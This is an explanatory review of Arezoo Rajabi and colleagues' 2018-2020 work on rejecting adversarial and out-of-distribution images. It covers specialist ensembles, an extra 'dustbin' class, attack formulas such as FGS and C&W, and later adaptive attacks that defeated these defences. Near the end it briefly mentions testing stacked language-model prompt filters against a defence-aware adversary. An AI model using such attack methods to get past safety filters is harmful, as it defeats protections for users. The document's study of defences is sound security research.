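# Arezoo Rajabi's early research on detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution images

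## What problem did Rajabi and her co-authors set out to solve?

Between 2018 and 2020, Arezoo Rajabi, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, worked on image classifiers that reject suspicious inputs. Image classifiers of the time had two well-known faults. A small, deliberate change to a picture could make them give the wrong label, and they labelled pictures of things that weren't in their training data about as confidently as pictures of things that were. Rajabi and her co-authors wanted to detect both kinds of input without first collecting examples of every possible attack.

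### The people and the papers

Rajabi dates her doctorate from September 2014 to June 2021. Oregon State University (2021) described her co-author Rakesh Bobba as an associate professor in its School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Her other co-authors, Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, worked at Université Laval in Québec. *Mahdieh Abbasi's Bio* lists Abbasi as a doctoral student there from 2015 to 2020, with Gagné as her advisor.

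Two of the main ideas were already in print when Rajabi joined:

- February 2017: Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, trained networks on different subsets of classes and treated disagreement among them as a warning sign.
- February 2018: Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, gave a single network an extra class for images that belong nowhere.
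- April 2018: Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, developed the extra class further. This was the first joint paper.
- August 2018: Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, widened the experiments and argued that the two faults are related. Azadeh Sadat Mozafari of Laval joined them.
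- October 2019: Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, asked which outlier images make the best training material for the extra class.
- May 2020: Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, returned to the 2017 ensemble.
- November 2020: Rajabi and Bobba (2020), in *Adversarial Profiles*, tried a detector for networks that are already trained, this time without the Laval researchers.

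Abbasi is first author of all four joint papers, so credit for the designs belongs to the group, not to Rajabi alone. According to a footnote in the first paper, Abbasi and Rajabi contributed equally to it. Abbasi's publication list, *My Research Interests*, places that paper at a 2018 workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, the October 2019 paper at the 2020 European Conference on AI, and the May 2020 paper at the Canadian Conference on AI, where it won the best paper award. The list omits the August 2018 paper. Rajabi later included her share of the work in a dissertation, *Two Sides of a Coin*, along with research on protecting private photographs.

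### How a network can be confident and wrong

All the early papers concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the period. A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Its first layers slide small filters over the grid and record how strongly each filter's pattern appears at each place. Between these layers, simple operations set negative values to zero and condense neighbouring values into one. A final layer combines everything into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

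p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives scores of 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities come to roughly 98%, 2% and just under 1%. The highest of them, 98%, is the network's confidence.

This calculation does not check whether the image resembles anything in the training data. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the network cannot give all of them a low probability, and the exponential turns a modest lead in the scores into near-certainty. Training does not correct this, because it adjusts the filters and other weights to raise the probability of the true class on the training images and does not penalize high confidence on other images. Researchers call a network uncalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right.

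The effect is easy to see with out-of-distribution (OOD) samples, which belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. In February 2018, Abbasi and Gagné gave printed letters from A to J to a CNN that classified handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. It classified the letters as digits with an average confidence of about 86%. A larger network trained on ten kinds of object assigned images of other objects to those ten classes with an average confidence of about 91%. The group calls this assignment of every possible input to a known class over-generalization.

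In the doctoral thesis *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi (2020) gives the example of a machine that reads the digits on cheques. Someone could feed it marks that are not digits and push through an illegitimate transfer that looks legitimate in the machine's output. Abbasi leaves shifted data to a separate field, domain adaptation. Photographs of house numbers are an example of such data, because they differ in style from handwritten digits but still show digits.

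### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Abbasi's thesis reproduces an early demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues, who changed several correctly classified photographs too little for a person to notice. The network then labelled them all "ostrich".

The simplest attack in the group's experiments is the fast gradient sign method (FGS), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

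x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L / ∂x)

Here x is the image and L is the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the true class falls. The derivative ∂L/∂x shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. FGS uses only the sign of this derivative and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For example, three pixels might have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, with derivatives of +0.03, −0.007 and +0.4. The signs are plus, minus and plus, so with ε = 0.03 the new values are 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83. Each change is about 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which is hard to see, but the effects add up across the image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so if the derivatives average 0.01 in size, the loss rises by roughly 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or 0.92. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's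 probability, so that probability falls by a factor of about 2.5, for instance from 90% to 36%.

The group also used four other attacks:

- Iterative FGS (I-FGS) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips the image so that it stays within a set distance of the original.
- Targeted FGS (T-FGS) picks a particular wrong class and moves the pixels so as to lower the loss for that class.
- DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and pushes the image just across it, which usually takes a very small change.
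- Carlini-Wagner (C&W) searches for a small change that makes the wrong class win by a chosen margin, written κ.

Most of the experiments ran on small public datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. Whether an image counts as OOD depends on the task. The group used CIFAR-100 images as outliers for networks trained on CIFAR-10, after removing overlapping categories such as vehicles, and in August 2018 also used CIFAR-100 as a task in its own right. For FGS, the group set ε to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on MNIST. The MNIST change, a fifth of the full brightness range, is plainly visible, though a person can still read the digit.

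### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the defended network and can compute its derivatives. In a black-box attack, as these papers use the term, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the defended one. This often works because separately trained CNNs tend to have similar boundaries between classes, but success depends heavily on the attack settings. In April 2018, Abbasi and colleagues found that an undefended MNIST network correctly classified 97% of C&W images made on another network with κ = 0, but only 22.49% of those made with κ = 20.

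Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In April 2018, the group defined a gray-box attacker as one who knows the network's parameters but not its defence. By May 2020, the group used the term for an attacker who knows what kind of defence is in place but not the parameters.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A white-box attack need not be adaptive. For example, someone who runs ordinary FGS on a defended network uses that network's derivatives but does not try to get round the defence.

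Rajabi and her co-authors focused on black-box attacks in their first joint paper, reasoning that the details of most deployed classifiers are not public. They assumed that the attacker has clean images but does not know about the defence, and they acknowledged that detection and rejection methods are easy to break once the attacker can see them. This assumption is a fair starting point for a new method, but good results under it only show protection against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

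### Why refuse instead of correcting?

The main rival approach was adversarial training, which tries to make a network classify adversarial images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean images and FGS versions of the same images, all with their true labels, and later researchers did the same with other attacks. When adversarial training works, it is more useful than refusing to classify an image, because the user still gets an answer.

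In May 2020 Abbasi and colleagues made two objections to training on adversarial examples. The first was that a large and varied set of examples takes a lot of computation to generate and can never be complete. The second was that training on one type does not necessarily protect against another. Here they cited Tramèr and colleagues, who found that a network that withstood attacks limiting the change to any single pixel was still vulnerable to attacks limiting the overall size of the change.

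Detectors trained on adversarial examples can also miss other kinds of attack. In August 2018 Abbasi and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network with an extra class that contained only I-FGS images. In black-box tests it rejected every FGS, I-FGS and T-FGS image, but only 14% of the DeepFool images and three of the 200 C&W images. These results are direct evidence about detectors but weaker evidence about adversarial training, in which the network learns to give adversarial images their true labels.

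The group therefore tried to reject suspicious inputs without training on any attack. Abbasi and Gagné had argued in 2017 for a rejection mechanism over trying to classify adversarial examples "properly at any cost". Rejection also has an advantage over adversarial training when the input is an out-of-distribution image. Unlike an altered picture of a 7, a letter shown to a digit classifier has no correct label, so rejecting it is the only sound response. But Abbasi's thesis notes a finding by Carlini and colleagues that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly.

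### The price of a refusal

Under the simplest rejection rule, the system answers if the network's confidence is above a threshold, τ, and otherwise declines. Abbasi assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and δ to a refusal, where δ is at least 0 but less than 1. If the network has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and δ for refusing, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.3, the system should decline any image that it has less than a 70% chance of getting right. However, an uncalibrated network's confidence is a poor estimate of p.

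Any such rule also rejects some clean images. In 2017 Abbasi and Gagné reported that a higher threshold rejected the vast majority of adversarial examples, but also more clean images. To track both effects, the ensemble papers use two error rates. E_A is the share of adversarial examples that the system both misclassifies and accepts. E_D applies to clean images, and in the 2020 version it counts both correct answers that the system rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a network would label 990 of 1,000 clean images correctly. If the rule rejects 20 of those 990 and accepts six of the ten wrong answers, E_D is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%.

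Neither rate reflects how common attacks are. If 10 in 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a rule that rejects 2% of legitimate images will reject about 200 of them to stop at most 10 adversarial ones. That may be acceptable for a cheque reader, where a clerk can review the rejected images, but it is harder to accept where nobody is available to take over.

An ordinary CNN makes this trade-off worse because its confidence is high on clean, adversarial and OOD images alike, so a threshold strict enough to reject the adversarial and OOD images also rejects many clean ones. To separate them, Rajabi and her co-authors used a specialists ensemble, whose confidence drops when its members disagree, and an augmented CNN, which needs no threshold because it can assign an input to an extra class.

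## Can networks trained on different classes expose an adversarial image by disagreeing?

Networks trained on different classes can often expose an adversarial image by disagreeing if the attacker made it on some other network. An attacker with full access to the ensemble can prevent this disagreement by making images that the relevant networks all assign to the same wrong class. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity*, revised the 2017 ensemble of Abbasi and Gagné and tested it against more attacks.

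### Choosing the specialists

The design relies on the fact that when FGS alters images from one class, the resulting errors fall mostly into a few wrong classes. FGS also takes little computation, and different networks tend to make the same errors on its images, so the error pattern in one network is a reasonable estimate of the pattern in others.

To measure the pattern, the group made 5,000 FGS images from CIFAR-10, 500 per class, and tabulated the errors in a "fooling matrix". Its entry c_ij is the percentage of altered images from class i that the network assigns to class j. Each row of the matrix then divides the K classes into two subsets:

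U_i = every class j for which c_ij > μ_i

U_(i+K) = every class that is not in U_i

Here μ_i is the average of row i. (The printed formula omits the division by K, but μ_i is an average according to the text.) The first subset contains the likely wrong answers for class i, and the second contains the unlikely ones and class i itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the network classifies 40% of the altered airplanes as birds, 25% as ships, 12% as cats, 8% as deer and 6% as trucks, with the other 9% spread over the remaining classes. The row's ten entries, including a zero for airplane, average 10%. Bird, ship and cat exceed the average and form one subset, and the other seven classes, including airplane, form the other.

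In the 2017 version, Abbasi and Gagné instead added wrong classes in order of frequency until they covered at least 80% of the errors. In the example, bird, ship and cat cover only 77%, so this rule would also add deer.

The group trains one specialist CNN on each subset, using only images from the classes in that subset, and fixes its probability for every other class at zero. Ten classes give up to 20 specialists, or fewer if some subsets coincide. A generalist trained on all ten classes brings the total, M, to at most 21, and every image has to pass through all of these networks. The group uses the FGS images only to determine the subsets, not to train any network.

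### The vote

Each row of the matrix puts a given class in exactly one of its two subsets. With ten classes, therefore, ten specialists cover each class, and the generalist makes 11. The system classifies an image in four steps:

1. Each of the 21 members votes for the class to which it gives the highest probability.
2. If all 11 members that cover a class vote for it, the system averages the probabilities from those 11. Only one class can win in this way, because the generalist has only one vote.
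3. If no class wins, the system averages the probabilities from all 21 members.
4. The system answers if the highest average is above 0.5 and otherwise rejects the image.

Suppose the image is an unaltered 4. The 11 members that cover the digit 4 should all vote for it, most likely with probabilities close to 1. The other 10 cannot give the correct answer, so their votes scatter, but step 2 leaves those votes out of the average.

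Now suppose that one of the 11 votes for a 9 instead. Step 3 applies, and the ten specialists that do not cover 4 now count, each giving it a probability of zero. The ten members that voted for 4 can give it at most 1 each. The dissenting member can give it at most 0.5, because it gave 9 at least as much and its probabilities add up to 1. The highest possible average for 4 is therefore:

(10 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 10 × 0) / 21 = 10.5 / 21 = 0.5

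More disagreement only lowers this figure, and the same limit applies to every other class. The limit holds for any number of classes K, since a full ensemble has M = 2K + 1 members and (K + 0.5) / (2K + 1) is always 0.5. The system accepts only averages above 0.5, so it rejects every image without a unanimous winner. It accepts nearly every image that has one, because CNNs usually give their top class well over half of the probability.

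Abbasi and colleagues prove a looser limit, 0.5 + 1/(2M), which is about 0.524 for 21 members. Their proof assumes that each member gives nearly all its probability to the class it votes for, so members that vote against a class give it almost no probability. This limit alone would allow a few disputed images to pass a threshold of 0.5. The count above rules that out without the assumption.

The 2017 paper has no such bound. Abbasi and Gagné chose a threshold of 0.5 because the ensemble's confidence on most misclassified adversarial images fell below it. Their vote worked the same way, so the same arithmetic explains the low confidence they saw. A threshold fixed in advance is convenient because many detectors need a different setting for each dataset or attack.

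Unanimity is hard to reach on clean images too. If each of the 11 members were right on 98% of images and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right on only about 80%. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, which raises that share, but it falls quickly on tasks where individual members are less accurate.

### Why separating classes does not block an attack

The 2020 paper also gives a reason why an attack should fail. Suppose an attacker alters a 4 so that an ordinary network classifies it as a 9, and 9 is one of the likely wrong answers for 4. Row 4 of the matrix then places 4 and 9 in different subsets, so at least one specialist covers 4 but not 9, and no attack can make it vote for 9. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the specialists covering 4 cannot all switch to 9, so that they will disagree and the system will reject the image.

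The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a win for 9 requires agreement only among the 11 members that cover 9. A specialist that covers 4 but not 9 can keep voting for 4, and the system will still accept the image as a 9 if those 11 agree.

Separating the classes may even help the attacker in one respect. The specialist trained on the digits that a 4 is likely to be mistaken for covers 9 but not 4, so it cannot classify an image of a 4 correctly. The attacker only has to make it score 9 above the other classes in its subset.

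An attacker still has to make 11 separately trained networks choose the same wrong class, and several of them may cover both 4 and 9. An image made on a different network will often fail to do this. But that protection could come largely from the number of networks and the strictness of the rule, whatever classes each specialist covers. Comparing the specialists with 21 ordinary networks under the same unanimity rule, or with specialists trained on random subsets, would have tested this. The group instead compared them with a single CNN and with an ensemble of five ordinary CNNs that differed only in their random starting weights.

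### Results against an unaware attacker

For the black-box tests, the group made adversarial images on a separate CNN. It used 2,000 images each for FGS and T-FGS, and 200 for C&W with κ = 40. The specialists ensemble used its threshold of 0.5. For the other two systems, the group chose the threshold that minimized the sum of E_A, the rate of undetected errors on adversarial images, and E_D. The table gives the percentages that Abbasi and colleagues report, with E_A in the columns for the four attacks.

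| Dataset | System | FGS | T-FGS | C&W | DeepFool | Clean-image error, E_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single CNN | 48.21 | 28.15 | 41.5 | 88.68 | 0.84 |
| MNIST | Five ordinary CNNs | 24.02 | 18.35 | 28.5 | 72.73 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | Specialists | 18.58 | 18.05 | 24 | 54.24 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single CNN | 59.37 | 23.47 | 51.5 | 28.81 | 12.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five ordinary CNNs | 36.59 | 8.37 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 13.79 or 18.5 |
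| CIFAR-10 | Specialists | 25.66 | 4.21 | 3.5 | 6.02 | 21.25 |

The specialists let through the fewest adversarial images in every column of the table. On MNIST they also had the lowest error on clean images, although the paper's text describes a marginal increase in that error. They still let through more than half of the DeepFool images.

Much of the gain over a single CNN came from using several networks of any kind. On MNIST, five ordinary CNNs cut the undetected FGS errors by about 24 percentage points, and the specialists cut them by another five or so. On CIFAR-10, the two reductions were about 23 and 11 points.

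On CIFAR-10, the error on clean images rose considerably, from 12.11% with a single CNN to 21.25% with the specialists. The abstract calls the increase small, which is fair for MNIST at most. By the group's own measure, E_A + E_D, the specialists had a lower total on CIFAR-10 than the ensemble of five ordinary CNNs only against FGS (46.9 versus 55.1). The ordinary ensemble had the lower total against T-FGS (22.2 versus 25.5), C&W (17.8 versus 24.8) and DeepFool (26.2 versus 27.3).

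The specialists have the advantage of using the same threshold throughout. The ordinary ensemble's clean-image error on CIFAR-10 is 13.79% in the T-FGS and C&W columns but 18.5% in the other two, which suggests that the group tuned the ensemble's threshold separately for each attack. A defender who does not know which attack is coming could not do that.

### Attacks on the ensemble itself

In the white-box tests, the group ran FGS, T-FGS and I-FGS directly on each system. An attack counted as a success if the system misclassified the image with confidence above 0.9 for the single CNN and the ordinary ensemble, or above 0.5 for the specialists. The table shows the success rates in percent.

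| Dataset | Attack | ε | Iterations | Single CNN | Five ordinary CNNs | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGS | 0.2 | 2 | 89.94 | 71.58 | 45.15 |
| MNIST | T-FGS | 0.2 | 2 | 66.16 | 50.64 | 27.43 |
| MNIST | I-FGS | 0.02 | 10 | 66.84 | 48.62 | 13.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGS | 0.03 | 2 | 86.16 | 42.65 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | T-FGS | 0.03 | 2 | 81.38 | 13.96 | 7.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | I-FGS | 0.003 | 10 | 93.93 | 45.78 | 34.20 |

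The specialists again did best, but the attacks were weak. Two or ten iterations is very few, and FGS and I-FGS only lower the probability of the true class. To fool this ensemble, an attack must concentrate the votes on one wrong class, and neither method is designed to do that.

On MNIST, I-FGS succeeded against the specialists only 13.63% of the time, compared with 45.15% for FGS. This is odd because an attack that takes many small, corrected steps should normally do at least as well as one that takes a couple of large ones. Abbasi and colleagues argue that each further step adds changes that pull the members toward different classes, which makes agreement harder. But I-FGS also did worse than FGS against the single CNN, where there are no members to disagree.

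The settings could be a simpler explanation. If ε is the size of each step, FGS could move a pixel by up to 0.4 in two steps, while I-FGS could move it by only 0.2 in ten. The fall was steeper for the specialists than for the single CNN, so disagreement may have contributed. I-FGS may also have searched badly.

He, Wei and colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, had already run a more demanding test in 2017. *Adversarial Example Defenses* examined whether several weak defences combine into a strong one, and the original specialists ensemble was one of its cases. The attack was adaptive, meaning the researchers designed it around the ensemble's vote, and they had full access to all the networks. They drew 100 random MNIST test images, dropped any that the ensemble already misclassified, and randomly picked a wrong class as the target for each of the rest. They counted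 an attack as successful only if the ensemble chose the target class with a confidence above 0.9997, the ensemble's average confidence on clean images.

Every attack succeeded. The average distortion was 3.87, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Comparable attacks on a single network needed 3.65, so the ensemble raised the required distortion by about 6%. For comparison, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.2, as FGS does before any clipping, gives a distortion of 5.6.

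In 33 cases, the randomly chosen class was one that the network often confused with the original digit. The specialists should have been most useful here, but the average distortion was only 3.06. This counts against the claim that separation makes these errors especially hard to produce. It does not prove that separation made the attack easier, because commonly confused digits may look more alike, and He and colleagues give no matching figure for a single network.

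The bound on confidence does not protect against such an attack. It limits confidence only when the members disagree, and He and colleagues produced images on which all the relevant members agreed.

The group did not test the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to make confident predictions even on clean images. Abbasi and Gagné's baseline CNN had classified 8,152 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In 2020 the group switched to a larger network for CIFAR-10 but kept the unanimous vote.

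The 2020 paper cites He and colleagues and responds with a gray-box test. The group built a second specialists ensemble, used it to make C&W images from 100 MNIST digits, and tested the first ensemble on them. The first ensemble rejected 74 and accepted 26. Abbasi and colleagues point out that some of the 26 were so distorted that they could mislead a person as well. The test is useful evidence about gray-box attackers, but it does not answer the earlier result, because He and colleagues made their images using the target ensemble itself.

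### The award, and how researchers judge such defences now

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Welcome to Canadian AI 2020!* (2020) confirms the 2020 paper's award and lists Abbasi, Rajabi, Gagné and Bobba as the winners. Rajabi's CV also lists the award but adds a fifth author, C. Shui, who is not named in the paper or on the conference page. *A Best Paper Award for Christian Gagné and his research team* (2020), from Université Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), describes the work as Abbasi's doctoral research, with Rajabi and Bobba as collaborators.

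By then, specialists in adversarial attacks expected defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are tougher. In February 2020, three months before the conference, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called such attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They reported that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, even though most had come with adaptive tests.

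One of the 13, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), also tried to make an ensemble's members differ. It trained all the networks together, rewarding them for agreeing on the right class while spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. The earlier *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) rewarded disagreement on randomly altered images and rejected any input that caused too much disagreement. Both methods reward disagreement during training, whereas the specialists ensemble relies on the choice of classes to produce it.

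Later ensembles have had similar problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cite the 2017 specialists paper among the precedents for a newer defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network and several image resolutions. On CIFAR-10, this defence kept about 62% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but only 11% against an attack tailored to it. The tailored attack changed no pixel by more than 8/255, about the same limit as in the specialists' FGS tests on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from methods based on adversarial training, empirical defences of this kind have all been broken. They also had to correct the first version of their paper after one of the defence's creators found a bug that had allowed changes up to ten times too large.

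Detection and combination can still be useful. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) list many detectors that attackers can circumvent, but they still consider detection useful alongside a robust classifier. For instance, if the robust classifier and an ordinary one give different answers, a detector can help determine whether an attack caused the difference.

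Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* that early ensembles failed because adversarial images transfer easily between similar networks. They combine different kinds of defence instead, and report gains of 18% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on Tiny ImageNet over the best single defence under non-adaptive attacks. They also built adaptive attacks, including one against detectors that use a consensus vote, and report that an extended version of their method beat the other ensembles they tested.

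The basic checklist has changed little. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows guidance from 2019 that calls for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has run long enough to converge. Researchers now apply the same standard to language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) treats a stack of filters against harmful prompts as an ensemble and tests it with an adversary who knows the defence. The paper reports that the budget did not allow an adaptive attack on one of the defences.

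## Can one extra class catch both unfamiliar and adversarial images?

One extra class can catch most unfamiliar images and many adversarial ones, provided that its training images surround the known classes and the attacker does not know about it. The augmented CNN also needs much less computation than the specialists ensemble, because each image passes through one network instead of up to 21.

### The two-moon example

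The group explains over-generalization with a toy dataset called two moons, whose points form two interlocking crescents on a flat surface, one per class. A small network trained on these points learns a boundary that passes between the crescents and continues to the edges of the plane. The network therefore assigns every point to one of the two classes, even points far from both crescents.

In slides for the 2020 European Conference on AI, Abbasi and colleagues marked four points outside two crescent-shaped classes. The network assigned each point to one of the two classes with at least 97.9% confidence. The group then added a third class. The network caught one of the four outliers when the third class's training points sat beside only one crescent, and all four when the training points surrounded both crescents.

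In February 2018, Abbasi and Gagné suggested that over-generalization is also "a possible cause" of adversarial examples. Training images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and an attack can push an image into a region where the network has had no training but must still choose a class. If the network assigned that region to an extra class, it would put the altered image in that class.

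*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) partly supports this idea. It assumes that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all images, and concludes that regular adversarial examples leave it. But it also considers adversarial examples constrained to stay on the manifold, and there is no obvious reason why a class for outliers would catch those.

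### How the augmented CNN works

An augmented CNN for K classes has K + 1 outputs. The last is the dustbin class, and softmax gives it a probability like any other class. Suppose a printed letter A gets a score of 4 for the digit 4, 1 for the digit 9 and 6 for the dustbin. If the other scores are negligible, the probabilities are about 12%, under 1% and 88%, so the network rejects the letter.

The full method trains the dustbin class on two kinds of image. The first is natural outliers, which are real images of things outside the classifier's regular classes. The group used printed letters as outliers for the MNIST digits, CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10, and images from 62 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, for CIFAR-100.

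The second kind, which Abbasi and colleagues introduced in April 2018, is a blend of two training images from different classes:

x′ = αx_i + (1 − α)x_j, with α = 0.5

x_i is a correctly classified training image and x_j is its nearest neighbour from another class. With α = 0.5, each pixel of x′ is the average of the corresponding pixels in x_i and x_j. The group reasoned that an adversarial example contains features of two classes at once, so these blends should resemble the output of attacks such as DeepFool and C&W, which make small changes near a boundary. A larger or smaller α would make the blends too similar to clean images and lower the network's accuracy.

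To find the neighbours, the group compared the images' features, which are the values the network computes just before its final layer. A CIFAR-10 image has 512 of these values and 3,072 pixel values, and distances between features reflect similarity of content better than pixel distances do. For CIFAR-10, the group added 15,000 outliers and 15,000 midpoints to 50,000 ordinary training images. A much larger dustbin would have increased errors on clean images, and a much smaller one would have given little protection.

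### What each ingredient contributes

In August 2018, Abbasi and colleagues compared four ways of filling the dustbin in black-box tests. An image counts as an error if the network neither classifies it correctly nor rejects it. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain CNN | I-FGS images only | Outliers only | Midpoints only | Outliers and midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
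| MNIST | Clean accuracy | 99.50 | 99.54 | 99.47 | 99.50 | 99.48 |
| MNIST | Letters rejected | – | 80.75 | 99.96 | 47.97 | 99.98 |
| MNIST | I-FGS errors | 74.10 | 0.00 | 37.60 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | DeepFool errors | 98.11 | 58.13 | 83.83 | 12.07 | 4.80 |
| MNIST | C&W errors | 77.51 | 54.00 | 66.51 | 29.50 | 15.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.53 | 91.66 | 88.58 | 90.38 | 86.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images rejected | – | 0.82 | 95.36 | 5.00 | 96.21 |
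| CIFAR-10 | I-FGS errors | 48.81 | 0.00 | 32.79 | 35.72 | 24.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool errors | 43.18 | 39.36 | 22.58 | 40.36 | 16.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W errors | 57.50 | 54.00 | 35.00 | 43.50 | 21.50 |

The full method made the fewest errors on DeepFool and C&W images on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the dustbin trained only on I-FGS images missed most DeepFool and C&W images and nearly all the ordinary outliers.

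The table also bears on the claim that a single fault, over-generalization, causes both problems. On MNIST, training the dustbin class on printed letters nearly solved the OOD problem, yet the network still misclassified 83.83% of the DeepFool images. Training it on midpoints instead removed most of the DeepFool errors, but the network missed more than half of the letters. If over-generalization were a single fault, fixing it for letters should have helped far more against DeepFool. The claim holds up better on CIFAR-10, where natural outliers alone roughly halved the DeepFool errors, so how much the two problems overlap depends on the task.

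On CIFAR-10, the full method rejected 874 of 10,000 clean test images. It gave 486 fewer wrong answers than the plain CNN, but also 388 fewer right ones. It also rejected some adversarial images that the plain CNN would have classified correctly, so accuracy on DeepFool images fell from 56.82% to 42.81%.

The plain CNN in this comparison could not reject any images. A fairer baseline would have been a plain CNN with a confidence threshold set to reject the same 8.74% of clean images, since that would also have stopped some of the attacks. The C&W figures are rough because they come from 200 images made from 100 originals. Sampling error alone could move the 21.50% by about six points either way.

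The April paper compares its method with one rival detector, feature squeezing, which looks for differences between a network's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it. Abbasi and colleagues had lower average errors on FGS, I-FGS and DeepFool, but feature squeezing's creators had reported no errors on C&W. Abbasi and colleagues noted that their own C&W images probably used a higher κ, which makes them transfer better. They did not run feature squeezing on those images, so the comparison is inconclusive.

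### Outliers the network had never seen

A dustbin is only useful if it also catches kinds of image it wasn't trained on. In August 2018, the augmented CNN for CIFAR-10, trained with only CIFAR-100 images and midpoints in its dustbin, rejected 92.29% of SVHN's house numbers, 87.49% of TinyImageNet and 84.80% of LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. OpenMax, an earlier method that recalibrates a trained network's confidence and then applies a threshold, rejected 45.37%, 59.00% and 68.34% of the same three datasets. The comparison is reasonable because the group set OpenMax to accept 90% of known images and the augmented CNN accepted about 91%.

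The CIFAR-100 network rejected only 16.25% of house-number images, compared with 62.40% for OpenMax, although it rejected 99.99% of LSUN images. Abbasi and colleagues still write that the augmented CNN outperforms its rivals on both CIFAR datasets.

The reported error rate of 67.75% for the house numbers understates the failure because it counts only images classified with more than 50% confidence. The augmented CNN has no threshold, so it also accepts less confident classifications, and in practice about 84% of the house numbers would get through. Midpoints did not fix this, since a version trained on TinyImageNet alone rejected 23.61% of the house numbers.

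The result shows the risk of not having a threshold. If OpenMax misses too many outliers, a user can make its threshold stricter, though it will then reject more known images. The augmented CNN, as the group used it, has no threshold to adjust, so the user would have to retrain it with different outliers.

### Why the white-box test says little about adaptive attacks

The August paper also includes a white-box test, in which the group moved clean images in the direction given by an attack and counted how often each path entered a wrong class and how often it entered the dustbin. With the augmented CNNs, the paths entered the dustbin more often. As a check, the group moved images toward their nearest neighbours from the same class, and these mostly stayed in the correct class. Abbasi and colleagues concluded that the augmented CNN is harder to attack because an attacker has to avoid the dustbin.

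This test shows where ordinary attacks move images, but not whether an attacker who knows about the dustbin can avoid it. FGS, for example, only lowers the probability of the true class, which it can do by moving an image into either the dustbin or a wrong class. An adaptive attacker would instead raise the score of one wrong class until it exceeded every other score, including the dustbin's, adjusting the direction after each small step. Such an attack can succeed even if most directions lead to the dustbin, since it needs only one that does not.

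In a simpler test from February 2018, Abbasi and Gagné ran T-FGS directly on augmented CNNs trained with natural outliers and did not allow the dustbin class as a target. Within two steps, the attack succeeded on 35.76% of MNIST images, down from 94.48% for the plain CNN, and on 58.93% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 86.86%. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.036. They acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rate.

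### From a histogram to three measures

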